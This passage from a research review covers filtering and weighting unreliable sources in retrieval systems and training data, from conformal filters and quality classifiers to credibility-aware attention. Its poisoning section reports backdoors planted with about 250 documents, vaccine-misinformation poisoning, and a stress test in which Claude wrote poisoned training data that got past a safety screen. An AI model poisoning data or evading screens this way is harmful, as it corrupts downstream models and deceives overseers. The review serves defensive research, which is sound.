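Hwang and colleagues did not test this case, because they generated each source independently. Merging the three copiers into one source before the first round would fix the example, because the right answer would then win by two votes to one. But the software would first have to detect that they are copies.

The researchers also tried the estimation step on real sources. It estimated that 17.5% of a set of one politician's claims were true, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated 16.5% of them true. For an X account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0%, while the researchers found 73.8% when they checked manually. The evidence came from Google News, which may well have returned fact-checks of the politician's claims, so that result is probably close to a best case. On specialised topics there may be too few other sources to compare.

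### Conformal filtering: keeping relevant passages at a chosen rate

The system still has to decide how many passages to show the model. Developers often pick a fixed number or a minimum similarity score without knowing how much useful text this excludes. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a rule makes one kind of error.

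The developer first chooses α, the share of relevant passages that the filter may lose. The threshold then comes from a calibration set of sample questions and passages:

1. Label each passage as relevant or irrelevant to its question.
2. Give each passage a score of 1 minus its similarity to the question, so that lower scores mean better matches.
3. Sort the scores of the n relevant passages from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
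4. For each new question, keep every passage with a score at or below the threshold.

With 99 relevant passages and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. The reasoning is simple. If a new relevant passage comes from the same kind of data, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold. This gives the guarantee:

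P(passage kept | passage relevant) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee's main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that new passages could be shuffled in with the calibration passages without making a statistical difference. A new topic, a redesigned database or a change in how people ask questions can violate this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the filter could keep 90% of relevant passages overall and still lose all of them for one unusual question. It depends on the labels too, which Llama 3.3 70B supplied in this experiment, with people checking a tenth of them.

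On the NeuCLIR test collection, the conformal filter removed 35% of the text with a 90% target. Keeping the 30 best passages removed 30%, but retained only 76% of the relevant ones. The conformal filter probably did better because it can vary how many passages it keeps for each question. Answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.69 without a filter to 0.72 with a 95% target. With an 80% target, the filter removed 53% of the text without a significant change in quality.

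The guarantee covers relevance, not truth. A forged notice that the bridge is closed is as relevant as the real notice, so the filter will normally keep both. Even if the calibration passages were also labelled for truth, the guarantee would limit how many true passages the filter loses but not how many false ones it lets in. Forgers could also change their pages after the calibration, which would break exchangeability.

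A developer therefore needs a separate check on the source. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system whose stricter setting selects up to three relevant documents from sites with a trust score of at least 0.7. Unlike the conformal threshold, a cut-off like this comes with no estimate of how much good material it excludes.

### Objections to judging pages by their source

Every list reflects someone's judgement, and that person or organisation may have an interest in the result. NewsGuard sells both its ratings and a chatbot built on them, and it shares the chatbot's revenue with the publishers it cites. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of letting a public body restrict what citizens can read, and mention letting users choose the sites themselves. An open search also selects some sources over others, but nobody publishes those choices, whereas people can inspect and challenge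 a published list. In the Icelandic test, 57% of the citations to news outlets with survey data went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and none of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, the country's most widely used news source.

Good information on obscure sites is harder to keep. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank may undervalue a respected academic blog, and even some official sites with few links. Lowering a site's weight instead of banning it can still exclude its pages, because the model reads only the top few passages. With Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, a blog post that matches the question perfectly ranks below any government page with a similarity above 0.56. A system could reserve a place for the best match regardless of its source, or pass the site's rating to the model along with the passage. Keeping pages from obscure sites may be worth some risk,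 since models in RAGSTRESS did much better when clean articles were mixed in with the corrupted ones.

Reputable sites also publish errors, such as papers that are later retracted. A site's rating averages over many pages and topics, so it can't replace checks on the individual page, such as its date, any corrections, and whether other sources agree. In the Icelandic test, 10% of the model's citations to the trusted site it cited most often were flagged.

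Pages written to look credible are the most difficult to handle. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false documents with labels from better sources were harder to push down the ranking. A label should therefore come from something the page's author doesn't control, such as a record of who owns the site. When a passage has no stored address, *MIRAGE* looks for one in the text, so a forger might gain a higher trust value just by mentioning a reputable site. Even a correct label fails if somebody hacks a trusted account. Hwang and colleagues note that RA-RAG would keep rating that account as reliable until it next updates its estimates.

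## Filtering what enters a training set

A developer who trains a new model can filter text much earlier than one who only runs a retrieval database. Most training text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots collected since 2007. The snapshots from before 2023 alone contain about 240 trillion tokens, which is too much for people to read, so developers use software to select what to keep.

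A model trained on cleaner data might learn fewer false facts and become better at judging the pages it reads later. But developers filter mainly to get higher benchmark scores from the same amount of compute, and this goal has shaped what the filters look for.

### From a web archive to a training set

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete pipeline that starts with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The researchers tested its steps by training small models on the text before and after each change.

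| Step | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Adult sites | – |
| Text extraction | Menus and other clutter | – |
| Language detector and first rules | Pages not in English, repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
| Duplicate removal | Near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Pages with few full sentences or many repeated lines | 15 trillion |
| Quality classifier | Pages with little educational value | 1.3 trillion |

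The text after the fifth step is the FineWeb dataset, and the text after the sixth is FineWeb-Edu.

The rules measure how a text is formatted. One drops any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, and another drops pages where at least two thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. These two rules keep a conspiracy theory written in full sentences but may remove a page of formulas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, found that a common set of such rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the maths, code and science web pages in the model's final training set.

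To find copies, the FineWeb software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If s is the similarity of the two pages' five-word runs, the chance of a match is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Pages that are 85% similar match 99% of the time, but pages that are 50% similar match only 5% of the time. A thoroughly reworded copy will therefore usually get through the filter.

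When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, the models hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% that was removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Perhaps good pages stay online longer and so appear in more snapshots. The researchers then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so a false page that stays online for years can enter the training set many times.

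### What quality classifiers look for

The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb removes over 90% of the text. To train it, the researchers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The prompt awards points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but has no criterion for accuracy. The classifier, a much smaller model, learned to imitate these scores and then rated all of FineWeb. Only pages that scored at least 3 were kept.

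A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 37% on the MMLU exam after training on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33% after training on the same amount of data from FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead defined quality by example. They trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and half were examples of good text, made up of instructions with answers, of the kind used to train chatbots, and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They then kept the 10% of documents that the classifier rated most like the good examples. Together with the earlier steps, this cut 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on that text plus some code and maths, scored 64% on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B's 66%, and took less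 than a sixth of the computing to train.

The team also compared the classifier with other filters, using a score over 22 tasks where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The score was 27.5 without any quality filter, 30.2 with the classifier, and 26.1 when the team kept only the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank, a link-based measure of authority.

Newer pipelines use more scores of much the same kind. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *CuraWeb* by reducing 185 billion documents to 6.4 billion, then sampling 2 trillion tokens in a way that favoured both valuable content and variety. CuraWeb gave the best result in a direct comparison of several open datasets. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1% over ten benchmarks after training on 200 billion tokens of CuraWeb, compared with 46.3% when trained on DataComp-LM, 45.3% on Dolma 3 and 44.3% on FineWeb-Edu.

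CuraWeb rates each document on nine qualities, including coherence, safety, knowledge and helpfulness, but accuracy is not one of them. The researchers say the filter that uses these ratings rejects documents mainly for flaws in form, such as garbled or broken text, rather than for factual errors.

Dolma 3 scored lower, but it is the training set of a fully open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers cut a pool of 8.1 trillion tokens of web text to 4.5 trillion in the final mixture. They also used quality scores to set how often each page appeared, so the highest-scoring pages appeared several times.

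Developers disagree about what counts as quality. Reflection tested the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages that its staff had picked to expose mistakes. DataComp-LM's classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's had 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Reflection's own classifier reached 0.91, but the company had also written the definition of quality that the classifier was trained on. Even so, the developers of a Japanese model reused FineWeb-Edu's scoring prompt, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

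### Style without truth

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training. It adds that this prediction is only a stand-in for benchmark performance and does not measure how good the document is.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects whether a classifier accepts a page. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then gave both versions to three classifiers. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

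Some of that rise is legitimate, because clear organisation is one of the prompt's criteria and a tidier page may be easier to learn from. But when people scored 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked documents on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. A forger could also use rewriting to make a hoax sound like an encyclopedia.

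These classifiers can still raise benchmark scores because they are good at identifying low-quality text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the gains come largely from avoiding text that resembles the bad examples, not from making the training set more like the good ones. But the classifiers may miss plausible falsehoods that look nothing like the bad examples.

### What a truth filter would remove

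Suppose a developer did have a filter for false documents. It catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. If 2% of 1,000,000 documents are false, the result is:

| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound documents | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |

The share of false documents falls from 2% to 0.21%. But nearly three quarters of the documents the filter removes are sound, because sound documents far outnumbered false ones. A second filter with the same error rates would leave only 200 false documents and remove another 46,550 sound ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. In practice, both filters would probably miss the same convincing false pages.

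If a filter for style keeps a tenth of all documents, and false ones are as well written as the rest, it leaves 2,000 false documents and 98,000 sound ones. The number of false documents is the same as with the truth filter, but their share is still 2%. If false documents were twice as likely as sound ones to pass the style filter, their share would rise to 3.9%.

The starting figure of 2% is made up, and the real one is unknown. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a small check in which they searched Common Crawl for keywords from exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, none contradicted it. Most pages did neither, and results on exam topics are weak evidence about subjects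 on which people deliberately spread falsehoods.

### How little bad text can do harm

A small amount of false text can affect a model if it all concerns one subject. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with misinformation about vaccines (*Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). The misinformation, about 2,000 articles, cost $5 to generate and increased harmful output by 4.8%. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

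The 0.21% left in the example is 210 times as large a share as 0.001%, but that doesn't make it 210 times as harmful, because the leftover documents would cover many subjects and often be outnumbered by correct pages on the same subjects.

The success of some attacks depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training set. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To get 250 past a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to publish about 2,500.

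This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Hardly any normal text contains such a phrase, so almost nothing competes with the planted documents. Teaching a model a false belief that surfaces in ordinary answers may take more documents, because the false pages compete with true ones on the same subject.

Training text can harm a model even if it isn't false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing and colleagues (2025) further trained four models on posts from the social network X. By one of their definitions, junk meant short, popular posts. As the share of this junk rose from none to all of the added text, a score on hard science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2. Training on clean text afterward repaired only part of the damage. Few developers would train on such a high share of junk, so the result is better evidence that junk can harm a model than that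 it does so in a normal training set.

Screening is harder when someone writes text specifically to pass it. In an Anthropic stress test, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that would make a small model misbehave, and let it practise against a safety screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In their tests on small models, some poisoned examples did little alone but created a backdoor when mixed with contrasting clean ones. Checking each document separately cannot reveal an effect that depends on the combination, so developers also need to test the finished model.

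### What heavy filtering loses

A strict filter narrows what a model learns. The three largest subject categories in FineWeb-Edu make up 48.2% of the dataset, compared with 26.5% in CuraWeb. Penedo and colleagues found that their classifier favoured education and history and cut back business, law, entertainment and travel.

Filtering for educational text can also make a model worse at handling dialects. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for a model trained on FineWeb and 575 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu, the educationally filtered version. On tweets associated with white users, it rose from 99 to 192. The filter worsened predictions for both sets of tweets, but the model was already worse at African American English without it.

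Some of these losses come from careless thresholds. The CuraWeb team relaxed or dropped several standard rules and exempted maths, science and code from them, so this step kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents. With the original thresholds, it would have kept 12.7 billion.

Mohri and colleagues go further, arguing that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on the sample and each filtered version, repeating the text many times. They then measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner collections. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample. Adding pages with their words in random order even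 helped the larger models, perhaps because such pages still show which words belong together.

The finding matters little in practice for now. The researchers estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on one standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They also expect an exception for false text that looks like good text. A model of any size should learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. If they are right, current filters are best at removing noise, which large models can learn to tolerate, and poor at removing the convincing falsehoods that even large models would learn.

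There is also some evidence that training a model on toxic text makes its toxicity easier to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. Models that had seen more 4chan text wrote more toxic text at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations. The researchers could then suppress it more effectively, with less damage to the models' other abilities. A moderate share of 4chan text, around 10%, worked best. The experiment only tested toxic language, and nobody has shown the same effect for false claims or unreliable sources.

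### Whether cleaner text makes a model more sceptical

No published experiment seems to have tested whether filtering the training set changes how a model treats a weak source it reads later. The benchmarks that guide these filtering pipelines test knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, but not how a model handles an unreliable page.

Filtering the training data could make a model better or worse at handling unreliable pages. The FutureBench results suggest that a model that has learned fewer false facts is better equipped to notice a false page. But a strict filter also gives the model less practice with rants, rumours and spam, and a model trained mostly on textbooks might trust whatever it reads as much as it would a textbook.

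Quality filtering may not be enough to stop a model from giving weight to impossible statistics. OLMo 3's training favoured pages with high quality scores, but the model still gave such statistics a lot of weight in Pradhan and Goley's tests. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text, it is unclear whether the filtering helped or hurt.

Penedo and colleagues have released small models that differ only in whether they were trained on FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu, so a first test would take little compute. Researchers could fine-tune both in the same way to answer from documents, then give them gold and counterfactual passages from good and bad sources. Both models have only 1.7 billion parameters and might fail for lack of ability, so a larger experiment would eventually be necessary. It should include a third model trained on the rejected pages too, with each page's source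 attached, to test whether removing bad text works better than labeling it.

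## Making a model weigh sources as it answers

Some weak pages get past every filter because they are well written or come from a site with a good record. A developer can leave such pages in the context and try to reduce their influence on the answer. Keeping them also avoids deleting a page that is mostly sound, or the only page on its subject.

Some of these methods change a model's weights or internal calculations, so outsiders can't use them on commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

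| Method | Credibility ratings | Access to the model | Extra calls to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | None | Prompt only | None |
| Training on credibility labels | Required | Weights | None |
| Scaling attention | Required | Attention heads | None |
| Scoring single facts | A model supplies them | Word probabilities | Several |
| Debate between copies | None | Prompt only | Many |
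| Background on publishers | Required | Prompt only | None in the simplest version |

### Telling the model to be sceptical

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared a neutral prompt with one that told the model to give its own answer if it judged the passages wrong or misleading. They used three kinds of passage. A language model wrote adversarial passages to support a wrong answer and guiding passages to support the right one. The third kind, untouched passages, were the best matches in the original database, which often lacked the answer. For example, when the question was how many episodes season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has, the search ranked an adversarial passage with the wrong number above everything in the database, where the best match was a note about television ratings.

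In the fullest test, the researchers planted five adversarial passages per question in the database and gave each model the top ten search results. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, on Natural Questions with one of the five search tools.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 75.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.2 | 59.3 |
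| GPT-4 | 44.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 28.1 |

The sceptical prompt helped the stronger models most. When a single adversarial passage was the only context, the prompt sometimes made GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B perform worse, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace the false answer with a better one. Even the stronger models did worse with an adversarial passage and a sceptical prompt than with no documents.

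When the models received only guiding passages, the sceptical prompt did little harm. But strong models can answer many of these questions from memory, so the guiding passages mostly agreed with the answers they would have given anyway. The result doesn't show that a model given the sceptical prompt would use a correct page about something that wasn't in its training data.

A newer experiment supports the main finding. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, which is unrelated to the similarly named RAGSTRESS, tested 15 systems with two prompts. The strict prompt made the documents the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the soft prompt let the model's own knowledge override them. The researchers counted how often an altered passage made a model give the planted answer to a question it had answered correctly without documents. These are the percentages on TriviaQA,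 a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Misled, strict | Misled, soft | Accuracy with unaltered passages, strict | Accuracy with unaltered passages, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 | 90.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 22.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 41.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

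The soft prompt reduced errors for every system, including the small ones, and did little or no harm when the passages were sound. However, under the strict prompt the model must defer to documents, which made it a weaker baseline than the one in Su and colleagues' comparison. Search-R1 and the three other search agents trained with reinforcement learning were the most easily misled under both prompts.

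Telling a model to check a passage can make it more likely to adopt a false answer. Lai and Huang tested a prompt called Verify, which told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On events before the models' training cutoffs, o4-mini adopted the false answer 87.0% of the time with Verify, up from 33.9% with the basic prompt. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained.

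The Verify prompt told models to check the passage and to give it priority over their own knowledge. In a comparison on 902 recent events, the priority instruction alone increased false answers, and adding the instruction to check lowered them again in all five models. On the older events, a different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told models to give priority to their own knowledge, restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under Verify.

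More specific instructions have had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley's checklist made several models treat sound statistics as unreliable too, while Zhang and colleagues' weighting rule led two Qwen models to use sources' track records, which they had mostly ignored before. When a model learned nothing about the subject in training, it needs information about the source, because neither a warning nor an instruction to favor its memory can help much.

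### Training a model to use credibility labels

One way to supply that information is to label each document. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) put a "high", "medium" or "low" credibility label in front of each document and trained models to take account of it. They labelled the documents in about 15,000 existing training examples, then had GPT-3.5 explain how to reach each known answer by discussing both the documents' content and their labels. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to write similar explanations, and called the method Credibility-aware Generation.

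They tested it on a news quiz with four options per question, in which three quarters of the articles were false. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt only | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

Without training, labels did not reliably help. They raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%. Part of the gain from training came from practice at answering questions, since a control model trained on the same material without labels reached 38.3% when it was given labels in the quiz.

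The quiz labels marked every false article "low" and every real one "high". In the training data, though, "credibility" meant how well a text matched the question, so the models learned to follow a label whatever it measured. Pan and colleagues also suggest personalising answers by giving high credibility to documents that fit a user's interests. A model trained this way would presumably also follow a forged notice labelled "high", but they did not test this.

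Better labels improved results considerably. On three other test sets, the 7-billion-parameter Llama averaged 46.6% with labels from a search tool and 61.0% when the "high" label marked exactly the text that supported the answer. No real system would have such labels, because assigning them requires already knowing which text supports the answer.

Other training methods do not need labels when the model answers. NOVA teaches a model to judge the passages itself, and Schuster and colleagues fine-tune a model to address only the effect of repetition.

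### Turning down the attention to weak documents

A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can also reduce a document's influence directly. As a model writes, each attention head spreads its attention over the earlier words, with weights that add up to 1. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, multiply these weights by the credibility of the document each word comes from. They first rescale the credibility scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

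s̄ᵢ = (sᵢ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Words outside the documents, such as those in the question, get a factor of 1. Each word's new attention is its old attention times its factor s̄, divided by the total so that all the attention adds up to 1.

Suppose three documents have scores of 10, 7 and 1. Their factors are 1, 0.67 and 0.

| | Question | Document A | Document B | Document C |
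|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility score | – | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Attention before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Attention × factor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Attention after | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0 |

The factors are relative, so the adjusted heads always give the lowest-rated document zero attention. With scores of 10, 9 and 8, document C would also get none from those heads, even though it is nearly as credible as the others.

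CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to false answers. To find them, the researchers took 100 questions with a false document in the context and measured the probability that the model would give the false answer. They then blocked attention to that document, one head at a time, and measured the probability again. They selected the heads whose blocking lowered it most. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.9% when the researchers adjusted only the selected heads, compared with 22.4% when they adjusted all 1,024.

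The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's answer exactly matched the reference, in per cent.

| Documents and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia passages | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| The same plus one false document, no defence | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| CrAM with perfect scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |
| Deleting low-rated documents, scores from GPT-3.5 | 26.6 | 57.7 |
| CrAM, scores from GPT-3.5 | 30.7 | 62.2 |

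Deng and colleagues report that CrAM improved results by over 20%. That figure compares CrAM, using perfect document scores, with no defence, and the gain ranged from 19 to 32 percentage points across three models and two test sets. When both methods used the same scores from GPT-3.5, CrAM did 1.4 to 4.5 points better than deleting low-rated documents.

If the scores were perfect, deletion would leave only the four Wikipedia passages in the first row. CrAM matched the first-row result on TriviaQA and beat it by almost four points on Natural Questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents helped because some of them named the correct answer while denying it. For example, a document claiming that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics still mentions Röntgen.

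### Scoring single facts

A document can mix true and false statements, so one score for the whole text is crude. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, split each document into short facts of three parts, such as "Donald Duck – creation year – 1934". A language model rates each fact's credibility from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. The system then ranks the facts by

R = α · relevance + (1 − α) · credibility

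with α = 0.4, the setting that gave the best balance in their tests. It picks a promising fact, adds it to the question, ranks the facts again, and so builds a chain that leads to an answer.

In one example, the system was asked which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as its mascot after Leo Harris's handshake deal with Walt Disney. A false document gave the answer as Mickey Mouse. The system linked the deal to Donald Duck and Donald Duck to 1934, and correctly answered Donald Duck.

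The researchers ran every method twice, once with perfect scores and once with scores from GLM-4-Flash, a language model. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the correct answer on two sets of questions that require several facts, with one false document per question. With no defence, 19.3% of its answers matched on the first set and 12.5% on the second.

| Method | HotpotQA, perfect scores | HotpotQA, model's scores | 2WikiMultiHopQA, perfect scores | 2WikiMultiHopQA, model's scores |
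|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown in the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 | 30.7 | 23.4 |
| Deleting low-rated documents | – | 38.6 | – | 23.4 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| ReliableRAG, passing on the facts | 53.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 29.9 |
| ReliableRAG, passing on their source documents | 55.1 | 32.3 | 43.7 | 23.6 |

Much of the benefit depended on the scores. On HotpotQA, the version of ReliableRAG that passes on facts lost 13 points when it used the model's scores, and it beat simple deletion by less than two points. The version that passes on source documents went from the best result to the worst. CrAM also did worse than deletion here, unlike in Deng and colleagues' own tests.

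Single facts are hard to rate. GLM-4-Flash's scores separated false documents from Wikipedia pages with an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance, but separated the facts taken from each with an AUROC of only 0.67. The second figure somewhat understates the model's ability, because the test counted every fact from a false document as false.

A better scorer would help. In a simplified version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with Qwen3.5-35B as the scorer raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%. That gain is several times the method's lead over deletion, though Jiang and colleagues call the differences between scorers relatively small. But any scorer that relies on memory will struggle with recent events, just as the answering model does.

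### Debate between copies of a model

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, dispense with ratings altogether. Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the same model:

1. Each copy answers the question from its own document.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with reasons.
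3. The first copies read the joint answer and keep or change their own.
4. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

When a model reads each document separately and settles disagreements by debate, six documents can take 21 calls to the model instead of one. RA-RAG also reads each source separately, but it settles disagreements by a weighted vote.

The researchers also built a test called RAMDocs, with 500 questions about names that several people or things share. A model asked when Michael Jordan was born should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leave out the false answer 1998. Each question has about 5.5 documents on average, including up to two false and up to two irrelevant ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

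The table gives results, in per cent, for debate and for a single prompt containing all the documents. The FaithEval questions here have conflicting documents and one right answer, unlike the questions about magnetic wood.

| Model | FaithEval: one prompt → debate | RAMDocs: one prompt → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
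| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate helped a lot when there was one right answer and much less when the model also had to tell ambiguity from error. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the single prompt it was compared with used only one call.

Reading documents separately protects a correct answer that few documents support. In tests with two correct answers, one was supported by a single document and the other by up to three. As the number of documents supporting the second answer grew, putting all the documents in one prompt led the model to omit the first answer more often. Debate, which has the documents read separately, was steadier. Adding more false documents hurt every method, but debate still scored highest.

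The copies debate using only the text, with no information about its source. They also have the same gaps in knowledge, so they may all fail to challenge a plausible falsehood on an unfamiliar subject, however many copies there are.

### Adding background on the publisher

A short description of a website could help a model that otherwise sees only an unfamiliar web address. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) tested this on 611 real claims for which Google returned contradictory pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over comments by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake".

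The descriptions came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the reliability of news outlets. The researchers used them to remove unreliable sites, used them to adjust the ranking of paragraphs, or included them as text beside each paragraph when the model answered. The table gives macro-F1, which weights performance on true claims and on false claims equally.

| Use of the background | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
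|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove unreliable sites | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Adjust the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Show it beside each paragraph | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Showing the background to the model worked best, though the gain was only about two points. Ge and colleagues suggest that ranking did worse because it reduces a detailed description to one number, and because a credible page may say little about the claim. Adding descriptions that a language model wrote for unrated sites did not clearly improve the results further.

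Accuracy would have been misleading because 486 of the claims were false. A system that rejected every claim would be right 79.5% of the time, more often than most of the methods tested. A majority vote among the paragraphs reached about the same accuracy, but its macro-F1 was only 46.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs sound documents as well as weak ones. Lai and Huang give each question a true passage, a false one and one without the answer, all similar in length and style. A simple measure of selective discernment is then

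D = share of sound documents the model uses − share of weak documents it adopts

D is the percentage of true answers a model adopts minus the percentage of false ones, so a model that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. On events after its cutoff, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the basic prompt adopted 71.6% of true answers and 71.6% of false ones, so D was 0. Verify lowered those rates to 56.0% for true answers and 60.9% for false ones, and D fell to −4.9 points.

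Those passages named no source. A test of whether a model weighs sources should give each document a source, date or track record, then swap these between the two sides without changing the text. It should also include some misleading signals, such as a low rating on a sound page, because real ratings contain mistakes.

The documents should cover several situations:

| What the model receives | What it should do |
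|---|---|
| One sound document | Use it |
| One weak document | Abstain, or report the claim with a clear caveat |
| A sound and a weak document that conflict | Follow the sound one |
| Two equally good documents that conflict | Report the conflict or abstain |
| Documents without the answer | Abstain, or answer from memory and make that clear |
| Several copies of one report | Treat them as one report |
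| Several independent reports | Become more confident |

None of the experiments with these methods compared the last two rows. If a test includes only one of them, a method could pass by counting every document or by ignoring all agreement between documents.

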